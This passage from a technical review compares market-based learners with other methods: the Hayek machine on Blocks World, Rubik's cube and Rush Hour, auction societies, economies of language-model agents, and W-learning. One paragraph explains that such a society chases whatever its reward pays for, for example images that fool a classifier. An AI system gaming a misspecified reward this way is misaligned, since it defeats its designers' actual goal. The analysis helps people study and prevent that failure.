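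A single mutation had to add several instructions at once to turn the short version into the full one. Baum and Durdanovic made this step easier with a new instruction, R(a, b), which runs a or b with equal probability. If b is better than a, an agent containing R(a, b) earns more than one containing only a, and a later mutation can replace the random choice with b. With this instruction, Hayek3 consistently found the exact count. But the loop took hundreds of instructions to do what NumCorrect did in one, and training ran perhaps 100 times more slowly. After a week, these runs could consistently solve only 20-block puzzles.

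### How other methods did on the same puzzle

Baum and Durdanovic also tried temporal-difference learning with a neural network, and genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by mutation and recombination. They made the task easier in many of these runs by ending the puzzle automatically when the copy was complete.

| Method | NumCorrect | Must declare the puzzle finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
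| Hayek3, best run | Yes | Yes | Almost 90% of 200-block puzzles |
| Hayek3 | No | Yes | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek3 with random choice | No | Yes | 20 blocks after a week |
| Temporal-difference learning | Yes | No | About 8 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning | No | No | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming, best run | In some runs | Yes | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block puzzles |
| Genetic programming, best run | In some runs | No | 80% of 4-block and 30% of 5-block puzzles |

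The neural network was seriously handicapped because it took a fixed number of inputs, so Baum and Durdanovic gave it only the top five blocks of each stack. On an eight-block template, its input left out the bottom three colours, which it had to copy first. It also had to evaluate progress after every move, and removing a block that covers the one needed next doesn't raise NumCorrect. When the network reached about eight blocks, its performance collapsed, then recovered quickly but never rose above that level.

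Genetic programming is a fairer comparison, because its programs used the same language as Hayek3's agents. But each program had to solve the whole puzzle, whereas a Hayek3 agent only had to make some progress. Hayek3 could also try about a thousand programs before every step and keep the best result. The gap between Hayek3's 200 blocks and genetic programming's four therefore reflects this search as well as how the economy assigns credit.

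In another experiment, Baum and Durdanovic evolved expressions in Hayek's language to evaluate positions, but the system considered only one grab and drop at a time and never got past single-digit puzzles. They concluded that learning sequences of moves was critical. This seems right for Blocks World, where a sequence can dig out a block, place it, and raise NumCorrect by the end.

### What the agents' language could express

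Hayek3's nested expressions avoided the solvency problem of Hayek1's rules and worked far better than Hayek2's code. But Baum and Durdanovic believed these expressions couldn't describe every possible computation. Hayek3 could therefore build societies that solve large puzzles, but not one that solves puzzles of any size.

Hayek4 removed this limit by describing the puzzle as a string and letting agents match patterns in it. In the notation of Kwee and colleagues, `babc:b:cba:` means that the template is babc, the copy so far is b, the middle stack is cba and the last stack is empty. One of their agents matches any string in which the copy agrees with the start of the template and the next colour needed is on top of the middle stack, and it moves that block to the copy. The same rule works for a template of four blocks or four hundred. A second rule digs for the next block when it is buried,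 and a third clears the copy when nothing better applies.

Baum and Durdanovic report that Hayek4 evolved a solver for Blocks World puzzles of any size. When Kwee and colleagues installed its five agents by hand, the agents built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 puzzles and 30 blocks within 1,000. But the economies that Kwee and colleagues evolved from scratch stalled at about five blocks. In their version, unlike the original, each agent had only one rule, large puzzles earned no more reward than small ones, and a standard learning update adjusted the bids. They had tried to stay close to the original design, so their failure suggests that the original result is fragile, though it doesn't refute it.

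### Rubik's cube and the problem of long programs

Rubik's cube was much harder for Hayek3. Baum and Durdanovic tried several languages, reward schemes and ways of presenting the cubes. In one set of runs, agents could compare the colours of any two squares but could not express that several squares belong to the same small cube. A second language therefore included the small cubes as a built-in concept.

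When the reward depended on solving the small cubes of a Rubik's cube in a fixed order, Hayek3 learned to solve about ten of them (the first layer and two more in the middle layer). When the reward was the number of correct squares, it learned to increase that number by about 20 on a scrambled cube. In a third experiment, only a complete solution earned a reward, and training began with cubes one turn from solved. After a few days, Hayek3 solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30.

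The last result is hard to interpret. Any cube can be solved in at most 26 quarter-turns, so 30 random turns of the faces should scramble it almost completely. Solving 40% of such cubes would be far better than solving ten small cubes. But one of the two models of the cube had only three actions, two of which rotated the whole cube without scrambling it, and Baum and Durdanovic don't specify which model this run used. They summarize their results more modestly, saying that the economy learned to unscramble about half of a randomly scrambled cube.

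In every version, progress stopped after a few days. As more of the cube becomes correct, improving it without undoing the correct part takes longer sequences of turns. If an agent's language has 20 instructions and mutation picks among them at random, a particular sequence of five instructions turns up once in 3.2 million tries, and a particular sequence of ten once in about ten trillion.

An economy can reduce the number of tries by splitting the work between agents. Finding two agents with five instructions each takes only about 6.4 million tries, but the first has to make money before the second exists. A stacker in Blocks World can do this by adding one correct block. On the cube, the first half of a useful sequence often makes the position look worse, so other agents won't pay for it. Hayek4 could express any computation, but it got stuck on the cube for the same reason. Baum and Durdanovic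 add that the shortest program a person could write for the cube is much longer than the shortest one for Blocks World, so an economy has less simple structure to discover.

Deep reinforcement learning later solved the cube without an economy. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCube, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network was trained on positions reached by scrambling a solved cube. For each position, its estimate was moved towards the best value found among the 12 possible turns. This passes value back from the solved cube, much as payments do in a market. DeepCube solved all 640 fully scrambled test cubes within an hour each, with a median solution of 30 moves. The earlier evolved solvers the paper cites were reliable only up to five moves from the solution.

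DeepCube's large network learned a good enough value function for the cube, and its search made up for the function's errors. This contradicts Baum and Durdanovic's doubts about very large problems, where they thought a function showing progress after a single action might be too hard to learn. Training took about 8 billion positions and 44 hours on three graphics processors, so the comparison doesn't show what a Hayek machine could do with similar hardware.

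The choice of value function still matters. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different kind and solves the standard cube only when it has been scrambled with at most 15 twists. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, simplified the training by teaching a network to predict the last scrambling move, which the solver then reverses. This gave a better trade-off between solution length and computation than DeepCubeA, the previous best method.

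In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025), Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues found a shortest solution for 98.4% of 1,000 standard test cubes, compared with 60.3% for DeepCubeA. They also solved 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. They call their system multi-agent, but its agents are separately trained networks that don't trade. Each searches for a complete solution, and the system keeps the shortest.

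### Fifteen Rush Hour puzzles

Hayek3 made partial progress on Rush Hour. Each agent's program could follow a chain of obstacles by pointing to the marked car, then to the car blocking it, then to the car blocking that one. Baum and Durdanovic trained the economy on the 40 commercial puzzles, removing many of the cars at first and putting them back as the agents improved.

Across all its runs, Hayek3 solved 15 of the 40 complete puzzles. The best run could solve nine at once and a typical run about five. Genetic programming with the same instructions never solved a complete puzzle, even when it trained on only the first one.

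The puzzles are not especially hard for a computer to solve one at a time. Random search solved all 40 and needed 209,923 moves for the hardest. Hayek3 was allowed far fewer moves, 100 plus 1% of the number random search had needed, or about 235 for puzzle 20. In *GP-Rush*, Hauptman, Elyasaf and colleagues (2009) solved the same 40 puzzles by systematic search, without learning or estimating the distance to the goal, and examined fewer than 500,000 positions per puzzle. Hayek3's result is therefore interesting as an example of learned cooperation rather than as a way to solve Rush Hour.

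Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek3 on the same puzzles they had used to make its training set, so the result is also weak evidence of how well it would solve new ones. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated new boards and kept the training and test boards separate. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model released in February 2026, solved 92.6% of the boards at the standard difficulties and 85.3% of harder ones, without further training on the game.

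### One bit of memory

In all these puzzles, agents can see the whole position. Kwee and colleagues tested a market in a maze where agents see only whether each of the four neighbouring squares is a wall. The learner starts at the bottom of a left or right passage, goes up to a corridor, and must reach food below the corridor's centre. Two squares in the corridor, one on each side of the centre, look identical. The learner should go east from the left one and west from the right one, so no rule based only on what it sees can work from both starts.

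Kwee and colleagues added a one-bit memory. Agents could read the bit, and some could change it instead of moving when they bought the right to act. After about 1,000 attempts, the economy had learned to reach the food from both sides. Its agents made sure the bit was 1 before leaving either starting square. At the left-hand corner, which looks different from the right-hand one, another agent changed it to 0. In the corridor, one agent moved east when the bit was 0 and another moved west when it was 1.

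This tests credit assignment well, because setting the bit earns nothing immediately and helps only when a later agent reads it. The payments between agents were enough to make setting it worthwhile. But the task needs just one bit and a few moves, and Kwee and colleagues didn't compare the market with another learner. They called the approach promising but said it needed much more work before it could scale.

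### Choosing among ready-made skills

The cloned Vickrey society of Chang and colleagues has a fixed set of agents and learns only how they should bid. But an agent's action can be a whole skill instead of a single move. In the Two Rooms environment, each agent controls a navigation skill that Chang and colleagues trained beforehand: opening a red door, reaching a green square or reaching a blue square. The society has to open the door and then go to the square that earns a reward.

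Chang and colleagues rewarded reaching the green square, then switched the reward to the blue one. They compared the society with two single-policy learners. One chose among the same three skills, and the other chose individual movements and never solved the first task. The society learned the first task from less experience than the policy with the skills, and it adapted to the switch much faster.

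After the switch, the door still has to be opened first, so only the second decision has to change. Chang and colleagues found that more weights changed in the single policy than in the society during the switch, and that they changed by larger amounts. They suggest that training the single policy on one decision disturbs others. The evidence is limited because each method was run only three times. The society also differed from the single policy in two ways, since it used an auction and had a separate bidding network for each skill.

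The actions in Mental Rotation are very different, because they transform images. Chang and colleagues rotated each of 60,000 images of handwritten digits by 60 degrees in one of two directions, then shifted it in one of four directions, which gives 480,000 possible inputs. (They report 240,000, but 60,000 × 8 is 480,000.) Agents could apply one of six rotations or shifts, and the society earned 1 if a ready-made classifier then recognised the digit and 0 if it didn't. Its mean return was 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so it produced a recognisable digit about 93% of the time. This shows that bidding rules can handle many inputs, but without a competing learner for comparison, we can't tell whether the auction helped.

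### Changing one decision without disturbing others

In their 2021 follow-up on modularity, Chang and colleagues investigated why a society might adapt faster. In their example, one cook in a burrito shop heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the result. If the meat makes customers ill, only the second cook should do something different.

Their criterion applies this idea to a learning algorithm. Let x be the record of an attempt, f the learner's current decision functions, and δₜ the signal that updates the decision made at step t. Credit assignment is modular if

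I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

up to a constant. I measures how much shorter a joint description of the signals can be than separate descriptions, for someone who already knows x and f. If it is zero, knowing how one decision will change gives no further information about how another will change.

No program can calculate I in general, so Chang and colleagues prove that one can check the structure of the algorithm instead, under an assumption that rules out accidental independence. One draws a graph of everything the algorithm computes and looks for a hidden quantity that influences more than one update signal:

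- Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the sum used to scale them links the signals for all the actions. These methods fail.
- Methods that look several steps ahead add up later rewards or value estimates and use the sum to update several decisions. These methods fail too.
- Single-step temporal-difference methods compare an action's value with its reward and the best value in the next state. They pass, provided that the sequence doesn't return to the same state.

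A learner must also keep the functions for different actions separate. Otherwise, updating a shared network for one action can change the other actions' values, even if the update signals are independent.

| Learner | Independent signals | Separate functions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No |
| PPO with a network for each action | No | Yes |
| Q-learning with a shared network | Yes | No |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes |
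| Q-learning with a network for each action | Yes | Yes |

Q-learning with a table of values also meets both conditions. Apart from their own society, Chang and colleagues knew of no method with neural networks that did, but they note that one could easily change existing single-step methods to use separate networks.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether modular learners adapt faster. In one type of task, the learner had to make three correct decisions in a row. In the other two types, it had to learn two sequences of two decisions, which shared their beginning in one type and their end in the other. After training, they changed the effect of one action so that the learner had to change exactly one decision. They made three such changes for each type of task, for a total of nine tests, with ten runs of every learner.

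The society adapted faster than both versions of PPO in all nine tests, although it had learned the original tasks at a similar speed. The difference was largest when the last of three decisions had to change. In that test, the society was 13.9 times as efficient as ordinary PPO. PPO with separate networks did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the society. In the same test, this version partly unlearned the two earlier decisions, which had been correct, and had to learn them again.

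A test of forgetting gave a different result. Chang and colleagues trained learners on one task, then on a second that required different actions, and then on the first again. The society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks relearned it just as fast. Here, separate networks seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting, even without independent update signals.

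### Is it the auction or the separate values?

These experiments don't show that the auction itself causes faster transfer. Payments, clones, random bids and single-step updates also distinguish the society from PPO with separate networks, and any of these could contribute. The most useful missing comparison, shown in the last row of the table, is with a single-step method that has a separate network for each action but no auction. Chang and colleagues tested only methods that learn from their current behaviour. That rules out ordinary Q-learning but not SARSA, a close relative.

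Their theory also suggests that the auction isn't needed for faster transfer. Q-learning with separate networks meets the criterion as well as the society does, so if modularity explains the faster transfer, both should benefit. At the equilibrium that Chang and colleagues want, the society's bids are Q-values. Inside one computer program, a designer can train each network directly to predict its action's value, without using incentives to make bids truthful.

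Wang and colleagues found evidence in a different kind of learner that local credit can help without a market. They trained a small language model on Rush Hour, first rewarding only complete solutions. They then added a signal for each move, based on how much closer it brought the board to a solution according to an exact solver. This better information about individual moves raised success from 32.5% to 64.7%, compared with 53.8% for the best outcome-only method they tested. A learned value network worked almost as well as the solver. The model had shared weights and used policy gradients, so it didn't meet the modularity criterion either.

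The case for the market is stronger in the Hayek machine, where payments also decide which programs survive and reproduce. Hayek3 had to discover its cleaners and stackers, whereas training a separate value for each action doesn't find new actions. But Baum and Durdanovic didn't compare the market with a similar population using another method of credit assignment. Such a population could keep the same language, mutations and trial runs, but learn the value of each program's results with single-step updates and copy the programs that improved those values most. If it also solved 200-block puzzles, the economy's success would come mainly from evolving useful sequences of moves and judging them locally, and the auction would be just one way to do that.

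## Does the auction work when the agents are language models?

Hayek3 had to find useful programs by random mutation, and it rarely found long ones. An agent that runs on a language model can be a few lines of English, and changing one word can change what it does in a sensible way. Qi and colleagues rebuilt Baum's economy with such agents in *Economy of Minds* and tried it on five kinds of task.

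### Prompts with a price

All the agents in a society run on the same language model, whose parameters never change. An agent consists of a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a bid and a balance of money. At each step, the model uses each agent's wake-up prompt to decide whether that agent should act on the current state. Among the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts and pays its full bid to the previous winner, or to "the house" if it is the first to act. In the pseudocode, the agent that acts last collects the reward for the task.

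Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and they solve a problem worth 10 in that order. The planner makes 2, the executor 1 and the verifier 4. The total is 7, the reward minus the first bid, as in the Hayek machine.

This is Baum's first-price design with fixed bids. The second-price theorems of Chang and colleagues don't apply, because winners pay their own bids and agents never adjust their bids. Each agent here bids the same amount every time, whereas Hayek3's agents could bid more as a puzzle neared completion.

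Frozen bids cause problems when agents have to repeat steps. If the verifier finds an error and the executor has to act again, the verifier has paid 6 for a state it sells for 5. Each correction therefore moves 1 from the verifier to the executor. After four corrections the verifier has lost its profit on the problem, even if all four were necessary. Baum and Durdanovic's obstacle-stopping rule went broke for the same reason.

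The first time a new agent wakes up, it bids slightly more than the highest-bidding rival, as in Kwee and colleagues' ε-bid scheme, and then keeps that bid permanently. A newcomer that first wakes up against a rival bidding 8 will bid a little over 8 everywhere, including in situations where acting is worth only 2. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, one constant bid for all agents, and bids proportional to wealth. They say the rule of outbidding once and keeping that bid worked best, but give no figures.

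Every agent pays rent at regular intervals, and the system removes agents that run out of money. A prompt generator creates replacements either by making a small change to the richest agent's prompt, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompt to correct its mistake, which they call exploration.

During testing, the society stops changing and no money moves. The economy is then just a ranked list of prompts, and at each step the highest-ranked prompt that applies gets to act.

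### Where the money comes from

The trades conserve money, except for the first payment in each task. The total amount of money in the economy can still change, because money enters as reward and as starting balances that no parent pays for, and leaves through rent and payments to the house.

Unlike the Hayek machine, this economy doesn't cap bids by wealth, so an agent can spend more than it has. Repeating the task after a bankruptcy cancels the payments from that attempt but doesn't recover what the agent lost on earlier tasks. If a newcomer starts with 10 units and loses 3 on each of three tasks, up to 9 units of outside money have reached other agents. A fourth loss of 3 bankrupts the newcomer, and the system cancels only the payments from that fourth attempt.

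### What the theorems need

The most useful theorem in *Economy of Minds* is the one discussed earlier, which shows that selection pushes surviving bids towards the value of acting. The others mostly show what would follow if the bids were already good.

One theorem covers tasks that give a reward only at the end. If every auction winner's Q-value is within ε of the best eligible agent's, the society's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most ε per step, with later steps discounted. Over ten steps with an ε of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The bound doesn't require extra rewards for partial progress, but the theorem doesn't show how the society gets such good winners without them.

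Another theorem compares the auction with a central coordinator that always picks the best eligible agent. If every bid is within β of the corresponding Q-value, the auction loses at most 2β per step. If β shrinks towards zero as training continues, so does the average loss. But the error of a frozen bid often can't shrink to zero. If an agent's action is worth 2 in one situation and 8 in another, its best single bid is 5, which is off by 3 in both. To be more accurate, the agent would need a separate bid for each situation, or a wake-up prompt narrow enough to exclude one of them.

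Two further results describe the payments as a way of assigning credit. If the next winner pays exactly what the remaining task is worth, the payment works like a Bellman update, and it also measures how much the seller's subtask added to the final outcome, up to a baseline. Qi and colleagues call the second result "Shapley-like", after the Shapley value, which averages a member's contribution to a group over every order in which the members could join. Their version uses only the order in which the agents acted, and it assumes the accurate prices that the economy is supposed to produce.

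### Five tasks, and what counts as a result

Qi and colleagues mostly compared societies of restricted agents with a single unrestricted agent that had every tool. On MATH, the restricted agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments) at a time. On the finance benchmark, each had one of four tools. The usual single-agent baseline was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools.

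| Task | Model | Society | Comparison | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best | 51.9%, single agent | Number not given |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | 44.3%, single agent | Number not given |
| Questions about company filings | Not named | 60.0% after training | 45.0%, ReAct; 50.0%, GEA | Number not given |
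| Open-ended science questions | Gemini-3-Flash | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best, GEA | Checkpoints during training |
| Mapping computations onto a chip (lower is better) | Gemma-4-31B | 39.3 | 43.1, ReAct; 80.2, DOSA | Number not given |
| Cost of sending data between clouds (lower is better) | GPT-5-mini | $673 mean, $657 best | $930, OpenEvolve | 3 attempts |

On MATH, a society of Llama agents went from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, which is the headline result and beats the single agent's 51.9%. The mean is 43.9%, well below the single agent, but it isn't clear what the mean covers. On the science questions, "best run" means the best checkpoint reached during training. If that is also true of MATH, the mean includes societies that had hardly trained. The 51.9% is also an officially reported score for Llama, not a run of the same model under matched conditions.

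Training order also affected accuracy. Societies that saw the 100 training problems from easy to hard finished at about 57%, while those that saw them in reverse finished at about 47%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from about 10% to 20%.

The finance test had only 20 questions, so 60.0% is 12 correct answers, compared with nine for ReAct. GEA, which improves unrestricted agents by letting them share experience, got ten, as did a group of restricted agents that debated one another. On the science test, which also had 20 questions, the society's best score was four correct answers and GEA's was one.

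For the chip task, the score is energy multiplied by running time, averaged over 24 parts of an image-recognition network, so lower is better. The society scored 39.3, half the score of DOSA, a specialised optimisation method without a language model. But the single ReAct agent scored 43.1, which is about nine-tenths of the same improvement over DOSA. The society's score was 9% lower than the single agent's.

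The clearest margin is on the cloud task, where agents edit a program that chooses routes for data. The starting program costs about $1,035. The agents' three attempts averaged $673, while OpenEvolve, which evolves programs with a single coding agent, reached $930. Qi and colleagues report that their society needed only 30 episodes, compared with OpenEvolve's 300 iterations, but an episode can contain many actions. The ten episodes whose steps they list averaged 10.7 actions each, and at that rate 30 episodes would contain about 320.

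### How much does the auction add?

The best evidence comes from the finance benchmark, where Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Removing either of the two ways of writing new prompts lowered it by 19 points or more. On these figures, evolving the prompts matters far more than letting the highest bidder act. In the MATH ablations described earlier, changing the rent or the rewards lowered the mean by two to five points.

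The comparison is hard to interpret, though. Without exploration, the society's score fell from 45.0% before training to 26.0%, perhaps because agents with a necessary tool went bankrupt and no suitable agent replaced them. Payments also determine which agents are rich enough to copy, and Qi and colleagues don't explain how agents were chosen for copying in the version without an auction. A better test would keep the prompt generator and the number of new agents the same but choose the parents at random, or divide each reward equally among the agents that acted.

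GEA comes closest to being a system that evolves without a market, and the economy beat it on both benchmarks where the two were compared. But GEA's agents were unrestricted, so the two systems differed in more than the market. On the cloud task, running a group of agents 30 times and keeping the best program gave a cost of $999, which rules out luck as the explanation for the economy's $673. This comparison doesn't isolate the market either, because each of the economy's episodes continued from the last working program.

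The science run shows what prompt evolution can do. Eleven of 40 training problems succeeded, nine of them through descendants of one executor. The executor's prompt began with four general instructions and grew to eight more specific ones, such as to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. On an early physics problem, the society took ten steps and used all five roles. On a later protein problem, a planner, an executor and an answering agent got full marks in three steps, and the verifiers never woke up. (Another late problem still took ten.)

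So the economy learned, in part, to put more of the work into one good prompt. Qi and colleagues could have given that prompt to a single Gemini-3-Flash agent to see how much of the improvement remained. They say their case study doesn't establish which instruction caused which success.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all four finance tools would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while the specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. They attribute the decline to its prompt, which became long and cautious. Its frozen bid may be another reason, since an agent that can act at every stage has to bid the same amount at all of them.

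People still designed much of the organisation. They wrote the starting roles, and in the science runs they stopped a role from acting twice in a row and allowed only answering agents to give the final answer. The wake-up checks also use computation. With 14 agents in the society, the three-step protein solution could have required 42 checks for three actions. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team has so far tested societies of 10 to 17 agents. The team plans to compare them with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more time per problem, all on equal computing budgets. Until then, we can't tell whether the economy uses computation better than those alternatives.

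### Agents that learn their own prices

Gemp and colleagues criticise *Economy of Minds* because its agents "are not economic actors", meaning they don't adjust what they do to increase their profit. Gemp and colleagues also freeze the language models in their own system, but they give each agent a small network that learns its valuations and how much to shade its bids.

The first experiment used an artificial translation task to test how much competition the auction needs. Agents turn one language into another at different costs, and a finished job pays $1. Translating French directly into English costs $0.50, but going through Spanish costs $0.02. With one agent per route, a state often had only one possible buyer, and the market failed under all three payment rules. Under first-price payment, the lone buyer bid almost nothing, so the agent before it couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt.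 That left other states with a single buyer, and the failure spread to earlier steps. Under the Vickrey rule, the buyer bid honestly but paid nothing, and the platform had to create as much as $0.88 for the seller.

Chang and colleagues propose cloning agents, but Gemp and colleagues point out that a company has no reason to clone its own agent and compete away its profit, so they instead added rival agents with somewhat different costs. Two agents per route were enough for two of their four bidding methods, and four per route were enough for all of the methods. Gemp and colleagues then used first-price auctions for tasks with language models.

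In News Market, agents buy the right to search one of four databases about invented company scandals, and a sales agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, each of ten agents holds one paragraph, and the answer depends on two of those paragraphs. The costs below are per task and include the whole market.

| Task | Market of small models | One small model | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4%, 0.102¢ | 48.4%, 0.035¢ | 78.8%, 1.060¢ |
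| HotpotQA | 85.0%, 0.344¢ | 84.8%, 0.042¢ | 91.2%, 1.677¢ |

The auction came close to the larger model's performance on News Market at a tenth of the cost, but on HotpotQA it only matched the small model working alone, at eight times the cost.

Most of HotpotQA's extra cost comes from an assessor, a central language model that scores every agent from 0 to 10 before each auction. The agents' networks turn these scores into bids. For News Market, the assessor's prompt contains instructions to score the databases highly and the sales agent 0 or 1 while facts are missing, so the right order of work is already in the prompt. Gemp and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to skip the auction and let the agent with the highest score act.

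Bidding does affect the success rate, at least when agents bid badly. With the same assessor, agents that learned their bids with PPO succeeded only 40.0% of the time. PPO compared each profit with the agent's past average. As competition grew and margins shrank, even winning bids earned less than that average, so training lowered bids when agents needed to raise them.

PPO worked better on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Agents bid to write, check or improve a solution, and a submitter bids to stop. The auction solved 74.8% of the held-out problems, while a language model that decided when to continue solved 72.6% with nearly the same number of improvements per problem. This is the fairest comparison with a central controller in these experiments, and the auction's advantage is small but statistically significant.

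Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, calculate how much value uneven shading can destroy in one first-price auction for one user's prompt. At equilibrium, the auction always keeps at least 63% of the value that the best allocation would produce. If a second agent's value is always at least a fraction α of the average best value, the guarantee rises to

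0.632 + 0.368α

or about 82% when α is one half. Competition that sometimes fails is worth less. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value only 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63%, but with four such agents it is 74%. These results don't cover a chain of auctions.

### Asking a model what it would pay

Trivedi and colleagues assume that agents know how much a task is worth to them, but language models often don't. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 software tasks. The models solved 75% to 81% of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. In simulated auctions, GPT-5.2 underestimated itself so badly that it won 5.4% of the time and earned $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it would have earned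 with perfect knowledge.

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a market for 50 of the tasks. Its agents name the payment they want instead of buying the right to act, but the market still depends on their estimates. The market solved 29 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. The advantage seems to come from having six different models, since the same six solved 27 when a central model assigned the tasks. A second run of the market solved only 23, largely because the overconfident Gemini kept winning tasks. Telling each model its past success rate raised the market's score to 28. None of these differences is conclusive, because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks.

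A language model may bid badly even when it has an accurate value for the item. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes language models that bid below an item's value in second-price auctions, as a bidder would in a first-price auction. In one case, GPT-4o bid $33.90 for an item worth $34 to leave itself a profit, although the second-price rule already does that by charging the winner only the second-highest bid. In another, Gemini bid $8.50 for an item worth $17. Chang and colleagues' small networks could learn from their profits, whereas a language model has to recognise that the rule has changed.

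### Paying to speak, or to read

*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a network to set the bids, but its agents bid for the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and the network predicts how much it would help the team. The agent's bid is this predicted value, relative to those of the other drafts, divided by the message's length. A VCG auction then picks the set of messages that has the highest total bid while staying within a token limit. The system scored 84.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On a set of school mathematics problems it used 6.25 million tokens, while some rival methods used tens of millions.

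The system is more like a budget with auction prices than an economy. Winners' payments are penalties in training rather than transfers to earlier speakers, and all the agents share the reward for the team's progress. A less useful message can also win the auction, because length both lowers a message's bid and uses up the token limit. Suppose there is room for three units of text. A message worth 6 that takes up all three units gets a bid of 2, while a message worth 3 that takes up one unit gets a bid of 3. The shorter message wins, which leaves too little room for the more useful one.

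Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed something closer to Baum's economy in 2025, but haven't tested it. Their agents would buy a partly finished chain of reasoning, add a step and sell it on, and human feedback on the final answer would provide the reward. *Economy of Minds* does much the same with automatically scored tasks. In the wide version of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market, agents would buy access to only parts of the text, so that payments could go to the earlier steps that proved useful.

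Text is harder to sell than a Blocks World position because a buyer can't judge a piece of reasoning without reading it, and once it has read the text, it has no reason to pay. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that the buyer have a second language model read the text and place the bid, and then delete that model's context.

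## Can agents with different goals share one auction?

In all the economies described so far, agents gain only by making money. Apart from starting balances and the money that some payment rules create, all of that money comes from a single reward signal. In the basic market of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, only one line of the algorithm brings in money from the environment, by adding the reward to the winner's wealth. A cleaner and a stacker in Hayek3 do opposite things to the same pile of blocks, but both depend on the reward for a correct copy.

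The society therefore pursues whatever the signal pays for, even when the signal is wrong. In Mental Rotation, Chang and colleagues paid their society 1 whenever a ready-made classifier recognised the digit. An unreadable image that fooled the classifier would also earn 1, and the auctions would pass that money back to every agent that helped to produce it. Conserved money and truthful bidding don't prevent this, because they only make the society better at earning the reward it is offered.

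Many systems have more than one goal. A robot may have to deliver parcels and keep its battery charged. A designer can combine the two in one reward, but must first decide how many parcels a full battery is worth. The designer can instead give each goal its own agent and reward, and let the agents compete for control. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, treats choosing between conflicting goals as a separate problem from pursuing one goal well. Humphrys points out that competition in Baum's economy is only a way to find good rules for a single goal.

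### Competing by what each agent would lose

In W-learning (Humphrys, 1995), each agent learns Q-values for its own reward and suggests the action it values most, with a weight W. The agent with the highest weight acts. Humphrys's example is a robot with two agents, Food and Hide. Hide always suggests going to the nest, with a weight of 9. Food suggests going to food, with a weight of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it is carrying food. The robot therefore fetches food and brings it home, although neither agent has a plan for doing both.

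The agents learn their weights by losing. When another agent's action takes the world from state x to state y, each losing agent i makes the update

Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(x) + α [ Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b)) ]

Here aᵢ is the action that agent i suggested, rᵢ is the reward it received after the winner's action was taken, and the maximum is over the actions b available in y. The step size α falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The term in square brackets is what the agent expected from its own action minus what it got from the winner's, so the weight comes to estimate how much the agent loses on average when another agent's action is taken instead of its own.

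Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where its two agents have these Q-values:

| Agent | Going left | Going right | Loss if the other agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Charger | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Both weights start at 0, and Parcel happens to be in control. The robot goes left, Charger gets 3 instead of 9, and its weight rises to 6. The next time the robot reaches the junction, Charger sends it right. Parcel's weight rises to 2, which isn't enough to regain control. If the agents had bid their Q-values, Parcel would have won 10 to 9, even though it has much less at stake.

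The winner doesn't update its weight. If it did, its weight would sink towards zero, because it loses nothing when its own action goes ahead. Another agent would then overtake it, and control would keep passing from one agent to another forever.

With three or more agents, the outcome can depend on who starts. In Humphrys's example, agent 1 loses 3 if agent 2 acts, agent 2 loses 9 if agent 3 acts, and there are no other losses. If agent 2 starts, agent 1 raises its weight to 3 and keeps control, because the others lose nothing when it acts. If agent 3 starts, agent 2 raises its weight to 9, and agent 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it.

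An agent can also benefit from losing. Humphrys simulated a house robot in which one agent was rewarded for identifying people and another for keeping strangers in sight. The second agent had to identify people anyway, so the first stopped competing in almost every situation. In Baum's economy, by contrast, two agents that favour the same action still bid against each other, and only the winner collects any payment.

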